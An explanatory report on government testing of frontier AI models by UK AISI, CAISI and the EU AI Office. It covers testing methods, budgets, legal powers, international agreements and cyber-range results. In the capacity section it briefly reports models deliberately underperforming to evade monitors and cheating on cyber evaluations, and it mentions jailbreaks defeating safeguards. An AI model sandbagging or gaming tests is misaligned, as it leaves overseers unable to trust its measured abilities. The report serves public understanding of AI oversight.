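# Government testing of advanced AI: capacity, independence and international trust

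## What government AI testing is and what makes a result believable

In government AI testing, which began in 2023, state employees measure what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and developers are the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or safeguards. Evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model is usually called pre-deployment testing.

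The best-documented testers are the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. It has had three names in three years, and this report uses the second, CAISI, for all periods.

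Neither office licenses models. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI then called itself, wrote that it was "not a regulator", that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published in October 2024, explains that the science of evaluation was too young to support certificates of safety. Outside tests could check companies' claims, identify weak points for developers to fix, and give governments early warning. State testers could also draw on national security expertise that private ones lack.

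### The testing bodies and their names

Britain launched the oldest of these offices at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the summit's second day, a number of countries and the leading AI companies recognized the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. The United States founded its own institute the same month under an executive order from President Biden, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A year later, ten members formed a network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*.

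| Date | Event | Name from then on |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain launches its testing body at Bletchley | AI Safety Institute |
| November 2023 | The United States founds its testing body within NIST | US AI Safety Institute |
| November 2024 | Ten members found a network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| February 14, 2025 | Britain renames its institute | AI Security Institute |
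| June 3, 2025 | The United States renames its institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | The network changes its name, with Britain as coordinator | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Autumn 2026 | The United States renames its center | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The new names reflect political emphasis more than changes in the daily work. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* observed that the American body's main role looked much the same after its 2025 renaming. The autumn 2026 renaming followed President Trump's order that agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that the order defines the new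 term as the same technologies that federal law already calls AI. The duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page closely match those of June 2025: voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations that concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

### Capability and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do for a determined user, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. A safeguard test measures how much effort that user needs to get such help when the developer's protections are on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates the refusals trained into the model from the safeguards added around it in the product, such as classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful exchanges. A prompt that gets past the protections is called a jailbreak.

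Results about a model's capabilities are easily confused with results about its safeguards. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score close to zero on a biology test, even though it still has the knowledge and any user who finds a jailbreak can get it. Weak safeguards matter little if a model cannot provide anything dangerous. In its early work with the company Faculty AI, the AI Safety Institute found that basic prompting broke some models' safeguards at once and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. These tests could not measure how much a malicious user would gain by getting past the safeguards. The institute uses "human uplift" studies to measure that, comparing people working with a model against people working with existing tools such as web search.

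Uplift studies are slow and expensive, so testers rely on cheaper methods first and do more intensive testing if needed. The AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Light testing is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If the scores suggest a jump over earlier models, staff spend another week or two manually examining individual successes and failures and devising new attacks. The top tier adds full red teaming, in which domain experts probe the model at length, and sometimes an uplift study. It can take several weeks. The institute said it was still working towards this ideal and did not know how often light testing would miss something that heavier testing would find.

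### A pre-deployment test from start to finish

The joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 is the easiest to follow, because US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their methods at length.

In both countries, such a test starts with an agreement that the developer is free to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the American office, CAISI, since 2024. They had renegotiated them by May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements cover joint research and evaluation before and after release, and they allow work in classified settings. CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

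The access that testers get varies a good deal. The Future of Life Institute asked developers, for its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), to state the highest level of access they had given outside testers. The lowest level is the ordinary interface with the filters that any user meets. The levels above it are the same interface without filters, then a "helpful-only" or base model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, then the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) without safety checks. UK AISI wants most of these, including a helpful-only version alongside the one meant for release, a way to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning. It also asks for conversations with the developer's own evaluators. CAISI says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The two institutes received an early version of o1 that lacked the full set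 of protections planned for the public version, and they had to work around faults in how it called software tools.

UK AISI prepares its tests before a model arrives because it has only a short time with the model. Staff write down the tasks, the comparison scores, the grading rules and the kind of headline claim they expect to make, and reviewers approve a draft of the report with the results left blank. Staff don't fix the final prompts in advance, because testers can tune them only once they have the model. The institute calls this process preregistration. It saves time and makes it harder to fit the conclusion to a convenient result.

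The tasks for o1 covered biology, software and AI development, and cyberattack. The cyber tasks were mostly "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text, so success can be judged objectively. The American team used Cybench, a public collection of 40 such challenges from four professional competitions. The British team used 47, 32 of them private. Keeping challenges private guards against their answers appearing in a model's training data.

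The model attempts each task as an agent. Software gives it a description of the task, executes the command it writes, returns the output and repeats. In the American cyber tests, the model got ten attempts at each task, and each attempt ended after 100 messages. Before the final run, staff tried the model on a separate development set of tasks, checked the results for faults that were holding it back, and adjusted the prompts and the environment. They ran the full set, went back to the development set to reduce the remaining bugs, and ran everything again. Keeping the development set separate matters because tuning on the scored tasks would inflate the score.

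Testers scored the models by Pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. This suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again. On Cybench, o1 solved 45 percent of tasks within ten attempts, or 18 of 40, against 35 percent for the best comparison model. On a single attempt, the averages were 35 and 30 percent. In the same exercise, o1 did not lead on the British tasks. It solved 79 percent of those at "technical non-expert" level, against 90 percent for the best comparison model, and both solved 46 percent at "cybersecurity apprentice" level.

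Part of that may be noise. The institutes estimated uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation across tasks by √(N − 1), where N is now the number of tasks. For a score of 45 percent on 40 tasks, this gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a 10-point lead is only suggestive, even allowing for both models having faced the same tasks. The error bars also don't account for how scores might have changed if the testers had built a better agent. Specialists from the American institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency also read transcripts of the attempts and gave their views on how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak.

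OpenAI received initial results before it released o1 on December 5, 2024, but the public report did not appear until December 18, according to the list of posts in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. In between, the only official mention of the testing was a sentence in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, where OpenAI mentioned the two governments' evaluations and added that they were "not included in this report". Customers on launch day could therefore learn that governments had tested o1, but not what they had found. The public report included a warning not to take it as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

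The AI Security Institute has said it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. Its findings also go to national security partners and international counterparts, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

### Capacity

A testing body's capacity consists of its staff, money, computing power, access to models and legal powers. Staff write the tasks and read the transcripts, and the body needs money to compete with developers' salaries when hiring them. The AI Security Institute reports having over 100 technical staff. Computing power limits how long and how often a model can attempt a task. The o1 testers spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they warned that the scores might therefore understate the model's ability. More recent British work found that raising the cap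 on computing power changes the measured capability and the apparent pace of progress.

What a government body can do when a developer refuses testing depends on its legal powers, and UK AISI and CAISI have few. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the scheme the White House settled in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, supervises general-purpose models under binding legislation, the AI Act.

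Shortages of capacity undermine reassuring results most. A skeptic can ask for the transcript if testers report that a model broke into a network, but to accept a report that it could not, the skeptic has to believe that the testers had a good version of the model and enough time and skill to bring out what it could do. Recent models make reassuring results harder to trust. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could underperform on purpose without detection. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had seen models cheat in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone also needs to check how a model got a high score.

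### Independence

A testing body is independent if neither developers nor politicians control which tests it runs, what it concludes or what it publishes. The two groups exert control in different ways, and a body can be free from one group's control but not the other's.

The obvious worry with private testers is that developers may pay them. One developer told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid some of its outside evaluators, but had never made payment depend on what they found. Government testers are funded by the state, but they depend on developers for access, which a company can shorten or withhold, and sometimes for staff. UK AISI, for example, advertises that its team includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such ties can create a conflict of interest, meaning a reason to favor or disfavor the company under test. But much of the expertise also comes from these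 ties, so a testing body that refused them all might gain independence but lose capacity.

A government can exert political control over a testing office through appointments, instructions and reporting lines. The American office belongs to the Commerce Department, but in the autumn of 2026 officials there were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An office's duties can also conflict. NIST lists among the American office's duties both evaluating American and adversary systems and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An office with both jobs may still measure honestly, but a foreign reader has reason to question whether it does.

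### Whose trust is at stake

Trusting a test means being willing to act on its result without repeating it. Few outsiders could repeat one, because the model is usually unreleased and UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

Developers have to trust the testers with an unreleased product and a list of its weaknesses. UK AISI tries to earn that trust by using code names for each company and exercise, and by keeping named lists of who may see what. In return, it wants assurances from the developer, including a guarantee not to log the testers' prompts, since the logs would reveal the test questions. Other governments have to judge whether a foreign testing body reports as frankly on its own country's companies as on their rivals. The public has the least information, often just a summary published after the product's release.

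What satisfies one of these groups can put off another. Secrecy makes a developer willing to hand over a model with its safeguards off, but it also prevents other governments and the public from checking the work. Companies also use test results to build trust in their products. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton called testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems", in remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. But a good result can build that trust only among people who already believe the tester.

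### Forms of international commitment

Governments promise one another cooperation in several forms that create different obligations. A treaty is an agreement under international law that, once in force, binds the states that have joined it. A state that wants to leave normally has to follow the treaty's withdrawal terms.

A summit declaration records a shared political intention and creates no legal duty. The Bletchley statement on testing is one example. Another came at the Seoul summit of 2024, where 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments should help define thresholds of unacceptable risk. Membership of a network allows a testing body to join meetings and joint exercises but doesn't require it to. A bilateral memorandum of understanding sets out what two governments or agencies plan to do together, usually in deliberately non-binding wording. Under the British-American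 partnership of April 2024, the two institutes were to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Britain has since added an agreement with Australia's institute and a joint statement with Germany, in May and June 2026.

Almost all international commitments on AI testing are declarations, network memberships or memoranda, so a government can abandon them without breaking the law. Promises between governments and companies are often not legally binding either. In September 2026, six American companies accepted safety commitments at the White House that were labelled "morally binding" and left the industry to regulate itself, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Non-binding commitments do sometimes last. In July 2026, more than two years after their partnership began and after a change of American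 president, the British and American offices published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

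## Staff, money and legal powers of the testing bodies

Britain has the best-funded testing body, but no law obliges a company to let it test a model. The European Union has such a law but, judging by its staffing plans, few specialists to apply it. The American office has neither a large budget nor legal power over developers.

| Body | Staff | Technical staff | Yearly budget | Can it demand a model? | Date of figures |
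|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than three times CAISI's | Over 100 | About £66 million, with a further £120 million announced | No | Staff ratio mid-2026, budget late 2026 |
| CAISI (United States) | Less than a third of UK AISI's | – | About $15 million, a third of it from a loan | No | Mid-2026 |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 planned | – | – | Yes, since August 2, 2026 | Staff plan May 2024 |
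| Japan | – | – | – | No | Law of 2025 |
| Singapore | – | – | S$50 million starting grant | No | 2022 |
| South Korea | – | – | – | No, though a ministry can investigate | Law in force January 2026 |
| Canada | – | – | C$10 million on average | No | November 2024 |
| France | – | – | – | No | Early 2025 |
| Australia | – | – | About A$30 million starting grant | No | Late 2025 |
| China | – | – | – | No, though a regulator requires assessments | Rules of 2023 |

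A dash means that no figure is given. Starting grants are a weak guide to what an institute spends now.

### Britain

UK AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million. Mint, which calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, reports that the British government gave it £240 million in 2025. The two figures probably overlap, since governments tend to award such sums for several years, and £240 million would last about three and a half years at the current rate. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026. Spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget to about £106 million. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions a larger sum, £500 million, but that money also has to pay for cyber defenses and for protecting schools,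 hospitals and councils.

The institute pays less than the companies it tests. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. A hundred people at the top of that range would cost £14.5 million before pensions and payroll tax, less than a quarter of the yearly budget. The rest has to cover computing power, other staff and research grants, but government pay scales probably limit salaries more than the budget does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, nevertheless credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government. They call the technical staff its most critical asset and warn against stretching them across other jobs, such as funding research.

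Those staff have to keep replacing their tests, because a test that all strong models pass no longer distinguishes between them. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network for its hardest cyberattack test, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported in December 2026. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments keeps her up at night.

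Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyberattacks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites such links as one reason UK AISI appears to have more influence across its government than CAISI has in the US government.

The institute has always depended on the companies' goodwill. The Star traces the institute's origin to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two years later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said at the Munich Security Conference that its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. He also claimed that Britain had built the world's largest government team for understanding AI capabilities and risks. That team has no legal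 power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this.

The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year later the government had not introduced a bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained about the delay and proposed making the institute the regulator. The Substack writer oliritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a government led by Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, should carry out the promise. The post argued that the case for regulation had relied on hypothetical abilities in 2024, and that models now had those abilities.

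Burnham has so far relied on requests. 10 Downing Street reported in December that he had asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and was "offering the expertise" of the AI Security Institute for independent evaluation. The cybersecurity bill his government plans to pass puts stricter duties on essential services, data centers and managed IT providers, but 10 Downing Street mentions no right of access to models among them. The institute hasn't asked for one either. In October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to help the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards.

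The weakness of this arrangement showed in early September 2026, when Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute, while OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before release. Asked about the report, the Cabinet Office said Britain had "the best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Later that month, both companies were expected to hold back new models, Anthropic's second refusal in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The White House had asked for the delay, and access returned after 17 days.

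### The directors' letter of November 29, 2026

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, 2026) describes another limit on what the institute can see. The four-page letter from the institute's directors, which the government published at Burnham's request on November 30, discusses developers' growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If this process needed no people, it would be recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a more capable successor.

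They called themselves "highly uncertain" but thought that, if nothing changes, progress in AI could outrun people's ability to supervise and control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were firmer about safeguards, saying that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

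According to Inc. Russia, the directors drew on three years of the institute's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26 percent of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing AI agents that each day did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a working day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

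Partial automation can cause problems well before that point. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any error those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. The directors also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which cites a Politico report.

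Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments and independent researchers therefore risk learning late what the models can do. The institute's main service is testing models shortly before release, which is too late to inform anyone during the months of internal use. Developers also set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders often cannot verify whether they keep to them.

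De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that much of their data came from the developers' internal assessments, so even the best-funded testing body had to take some of its central evidence from the companies it was describing. They did not know when progress would accelerate or by how much. They said that shortages of computing power and new training data could slow it, as could the models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day, adds that faster AI research could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and assess risks, which is the institute's job.

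They proposed a voluntary remedy. The institute planned to publish draft industry standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. If companies adopt them, the standards might bring the institute better information, but they would not give it a way to check a company that declined.

### The United States

CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year. According to Transformer, Congress appropriated $10 million of this, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government agencies' technology projects. CAISI draws the loan over two years, so its budget will fall back to $10 million afterwards unless Congress provides more.

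At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million. Britain therefore spends 5.9 times as much as the United States if the American total includes the loan, and 8.8 times as much if it includes only the appropriation. Published ratios differ because Transformer's "almost six times" includes the loan, while the Associated Press story in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* compares only the $10 million appropriation with the British budget and gets about one-eighth. If Britain spreads the further £120 million it has promised over three years, the ratio with the loan included will rise to about 9.4.

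CAISI's budget also limits how many people it can employ. A hundred specialists on UK AISI's top advertised salary would cost about $19 million a year, more than CAISI's entire budget. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

CAISI has also lost people. Its first director left in February 2025, the same month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss recent hires. Such cuts threatened CAISI more than they would an established office, because it was little more than a year old. In April 2026 the White House removed another head of the office, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. These individual cases don't show how many people the office has lost in total. According to Transformer, many people in Washington still rate its technical staff among the strongest there. They include Paul Christiano, who previously led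 model alignment work at OpenAI.

CAISI gets models to test through agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 and that Google, Microsoft and xAI made in May 2026. The agreements don't require anyone to act on its findings. They are also hard for outsiders to examine, and the Commerce Department removed its website's description of the three new ones without explaining why. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the voluntary framework the White House settled in August asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that the White House would not publish the framework.

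The American government has legal power over models, but CAISI does not hold it. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the models days before they went offline, and its head was reportedly briefed on their capabilities. Transformer concluded that the decision came out of a struggle among officials and business leaders close to the president, and that the evaluations had little influence on it.

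The AI Security and Innovation Act, one of two proposals in Congress that would strengthen the office, would write CAISI and its duties into law. The House Science Committee worked through the bill in the last week of June 2026. It would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the office or change its role, and that stability might help the office recruit. The bill would also raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but House rules keep a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. At the same exchange rate, UK AISI would still have 4.4 times as much, not counting its new money.

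The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs further powers. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with CAISI's work on safety. Some members of the committee have therefore considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has supercomputers and national security resources, War has expertise in military use, and State has expertise in diplomacy.

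A more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million for CAISI, which is more than UK AISI's current yearly budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee private organizations that audit models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

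Its prospects are poor. By the summer of 2026 its sponsors had not introduced it, and most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state AI laws. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. As Transformer describes them, neither proposal would let CAISI itself require an unwilling company to hand over a model.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power that the British and American offices lack. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these don't settle whether a developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can do this itself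 or appoint independent experts, and it can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

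These are investigative powers, which differ from what UK AISI does. The AI Office does not get a period under the Act to test each model before release. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, so the office's authority is less certain over models that a developer uses only internally, the case that most worried the British directors.

The AI Office has many duties besides testing. In May 2024, the Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants as well as technologists. Only one of its five units covered AI safety, while others dealt with matters such as robotics research and AI for social purposes. If the staff were spread evenly, the safety unit would have about 28 people, and not all of them would be engineers or scientists. This is a rough estimate from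 an old plan, but the true figure would have to be more than three times as high to match UK AISI's technical staff of over 100.

The office can partly make up for this by hiring contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance in evaluating risks such as cyberattack, weapons and loss of human control. Contractors can build and run tests, but the office still needs its own staff to judge the quality of those tests, particularly if it wants to defend a fine on a large company in court.

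### Smaller and newer bodies

Most of the remaining institutes are smaller and operate within older organizations. Japan founded its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and the country's 2025 AI law relies on companies' cooperation and carries no penalties. Singapore gave the role to a research center at Nanyang Technological University that had started with S$50 million in 2022. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than CAISI's appropriation once converted. France's institute, founded in early 2025, coordinates existing agencies and research bodies and is not a separate legal entity. Australia announced its own institute in November 2025 with about A$30 million.

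In South Korea and China, as in the United States, the legal powers belong to agencies other than the testing bodies. South Korea's institute is part of a state electronics laboratory. The country's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of the largest models and leaves investigation to the science ministry. A network of research organizations represents China abroad on AI safety. Since 2023, China's internet regulator has required companies to complete security assessments before opening many generative AI services to the public, with political and social content as a main focus.

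Small institutes can use some shared software that they cannot afford to build themselves. Several national institutes, and independent evaluators in the United States, use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for running evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In June 2026 the UK institute also released parts of the research software behind its own tests. Sharing software saves engineering time, but institutes still need a model to test and experts to interpret the results.

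### Whether small expert teams are enough

One view is that testing bodies can be small because developers have most of the expertise and are willing to share their models. Semafor's columnist took roughly this position on the White House framework, arguing that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does and that the real use of government testing is to give the state advance knowledge of what is coming. A few dozen good people might be enough for that if developers supply the model early and answer their questions.

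There is evidence that testing bodies can do useful work with little money and limited legal powers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 on a very small budget. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, without being able to compel companies to cooperate. Companies have their own reasons to cooperate, since fixing a weakness costs less before release than after a public failure.

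But comparing the two offices gives evidence against the argument. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. Both offices dealt with the same two developers, and neither could compel them. The main visible difference was that UK AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

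The comparison is far from perfect, because CAISI does some of its work in classified settings and may have found things that the companies could not publish. The two offices may also have had different access or looked for different problems. Still, finding an obscure flaw takes many hours of skilled attempts, so a much larger team would probably find more.

The argument also assumes that developers will keep sharing their models. They have the most reason to do so when a test is quick and private and comes just before a planned release. They have less reason when they use a model only internally, or when a test could delay them while a competitor moves ahead. A small team that depends on invitations will therefore have the least access in those cases.

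### Whether more staff would help without legal powers

Others argue that money matters little as long as companies can refuse testing. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". In IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, said of AI companies that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

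The September interruption supports them. UK AISI was the best-funded testing body in the world when it lost its early access, and doubling its budget would not have restored that access any sooner. The dispute over Mythos and Fable supports them for a different reason. The government had legal power and used it, but no rule required the decision-makers to give weight to the testers' findings. Even with a right to demand models, CAISI would still have needed a defined role in the decision.

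More staff could still make a difference, even without legal powers. Neither the British nor the American office had legal power over developers, but the better-staffed one found more flaws and gained more influence over policy. The EU has legal power but is short of staff. A company can comply fully with an Article 92 request by handing over a model, but the AI Office will learn only what its own staff and contractors can find.

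Legal powers could also have drawbacks. UK AISI tells companies that it is not a regulator, and a developer may speak more openly about a weakness to testers who cannot fine it. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the American government to build its own expertise and get more information from developers. But one of their criteria is that a policy should not create a new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. A duty to give testers access would meet part of that concern, because it is much narrower than a power to approve releases.

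The evidence suggests that staff and money determine how much a testing body learns from a model once it has access, and that legal powers matter most when a company does not want to share. CAISI already has agreements with five major developers, so more specialists would probably improve its work quickly, even under the present voluntary system. For Britain, a right of access now looks more valuable than another budget increase, though it would not fully solve the problem. The developers that held back models in September are American, and their own government had asked them to. Under a British access law, they could have complied and defied the White House, or delayed the release in Britain.

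## What published government tests have found

The best evidence of what UK AISI and CAISI can do is the work they have published. The cyber part of their joint test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 was mostly short challenges. Models have improved so much since then that both offices have had to find harder tests. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73 percent of UK AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier.

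### Simulated attacks on company networks

Real attackers have to carry out dozens of steps across many computers, which short challenges that test one skill don't capture. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for practicing attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

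Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates a network that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the result shows little about industrial attacks.

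A few weeks later, Anthropic gave the institute a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as UK AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

UK AISI concluded from these results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, because The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. The institute also promised to build ranges with real defenses.

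The institute published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy", in December 2026. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Zero Energy has much stronger protections than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

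Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarizes the technical report's many reasons for caution. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and one standard Windows protection was missing because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use. UK AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected parts of the network more easily than the designers intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization.

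Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could all have improved the models' results. UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in tokens, while building the range took months of work. The main expense in this kind of test is paying the specialists who design it.

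### What ten attempts can show

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times, compared with three for the first version, but ten attempts are too few to show that it was twice as good.

Suppose a model has the same chance of success on every attempt. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of chances that fit the observed result reasonably well. The Wilson formula, which works well for small samples, is

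[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31 to 83 percent. Any true rate between 31 and 60 percent fits both results.

| Model on The Last Ones | Complete attacks | 95% interval | Average steps out of 32 |
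|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | 17 |

A dash means that no figure is given.

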